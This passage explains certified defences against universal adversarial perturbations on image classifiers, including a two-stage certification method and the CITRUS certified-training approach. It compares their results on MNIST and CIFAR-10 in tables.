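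Sun and colleagues' low-entropy fine-tuning repairs a trained network without computing any universal perturbation, and needs at most 5% of the training images. On their CIFAR-10 network, it took 21 minutes and raised accuracy under attack from 15.4% to 86.0%.

### Certified limits on universal attacks

All these defences could still fail against a better attack. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within the budget can push accuracy below some level. Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations*, gave the first such method for universal perturbations. It has two stages:

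1. For each image and each wrong class, compute a linear function of δ that is never above the true margin anywhere in the budget.
2. Find the single δ that makes these lower bounds fail on as many images as possible. The share of images that still have positive bounds is the certified accuracy.

Suppose the perturbation δ is a single number between −1 and 1, and the lower bounds on two images' margins are 0.5 + δ and 0.5 − δ. Each bound can fall to −0.5, so neither image can be certified separately. But no single δ makes both bounds negative, so the certified accuracy against a universal perturbation is 50% instead of zero.

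The second stage is an optimisation over binary variables, whose number depends on the number of images and classes but not on the size of the network. Zeng and colleagues certified 100 random images at a time under ℓ∞ bounds and averaged the results over three runs.

| Network | ℓ∞ cap | Certified with separate perturbations | Certified with one shared perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small, ordinary training | 8/255 | 52.3% | 63.3% |
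| MNIST, four-layer, ordinary training | 6/255 | 69.0% | 78.7% |
| CIFAR-10, small ResNet, adversarial training | 1/255 | 43.3% | 46.3% |
| CIFAR-10, small ResNet, adversarial training | 3/255 | 28.7% | 33.0% |

To extend a certificate from n sampled images to all images, they subtract a margin for sampling error. At 90% confidence, this margin is about 11 percentage points for 100 images and 3.5 for 1,000. With 1,000 images, they certified that the four-layer MNIST network stays correct on at least 84.73% of all images under any single perturbation δ with a cap of 6/255. This is higher than the figure for 100 images because one δ has to work against more images at once.

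Another comparison in the same paper is labeled CIFAR-10, but its results are probably for MNIST. It lists accuracies of about 99% without an attack, and universal attacks with a cap of 16/255 barely lower them, whereas a cap of 8/255 ruined the accuracy of Shafahi and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network.

A low certified accuracy may only mean that the linear bounds are loose. Xu and Singh (2024), in *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations*, therefore train networks to be easier to certify. Their method, CITRUS, computes an adversarial perturbation for each image in a batch and adds it to the other images. It then draws a small box around each result and calculates how far the scores could move within the box. The loss penalises any box in which a wrong class could score highest. CITRUS does not add an image's own perturbation to it, because a perturbation that fools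 only one image is not universal.

The next table gives their CIFAR-10 results at a cap of 8/255. The certified figure is the average, over sets of five images, of the result under each set's worst perturbation. No single δ can do more damage to a set than that set's worst perturbation, so the average is a valid lower bound for the whole test set.

| Training method | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
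|---|---|---|
| Multi-step per-image perturbations (PGD) | 87.25% | 0% |
| One shared perturbation | 94.28% | 0.87% |
| One perturbation per class | 94.91% | 1.51% |
| SABR, certified training for per-image attacks | 52.38% | 41.57% |
| CITRUS | 63.12% | 39.88% |
| CITRUS with each image's own perturbation added | 50.24% | 40.06% |

CITRUS has almost 11 points more ordinary accuracy than SABR and a slightly weaker guarantee, but it is still about 31 points less accurate than universal adversarial training. For universal adversarial training, Shafahi and colleagues' attack left 91.8% accuracy and the certificate guarantees 0.87%, so the worst-case accuracy could be anywhere between the two. It is probably near 91.8%, because the box bounds are loose for networks that weren't trained with them.

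The guarantee lowers accuracy far less on MNIST. With a cap of 0.3, CITRUS reached 99.04% ordinary accuracy and 95.61% certified accuracy, so no universal perturbation within that cap can lower its accuracy below the certified figure. Willmott and colleagues' two-query attack fooled another MNIST network on about 90% of images at the same cap.

These certificates cover ℓ∞ caps and carry over only to very small ℓ2 budgets. No entry of a vector is larger than its ℓ2 norm, so a certificate for a cap of ε also holds for every perturbation of ℓ2 norm at most ε. The certified ε is 0.3 on MNIST, where Ye and colleagues allow ℓ2 norms of up to 5, and 0.03 on CIFAR-10, where they allow up to 2.5. Xu and Singh note that their method could extend to other norms, but their experiments use only ℓ∞.
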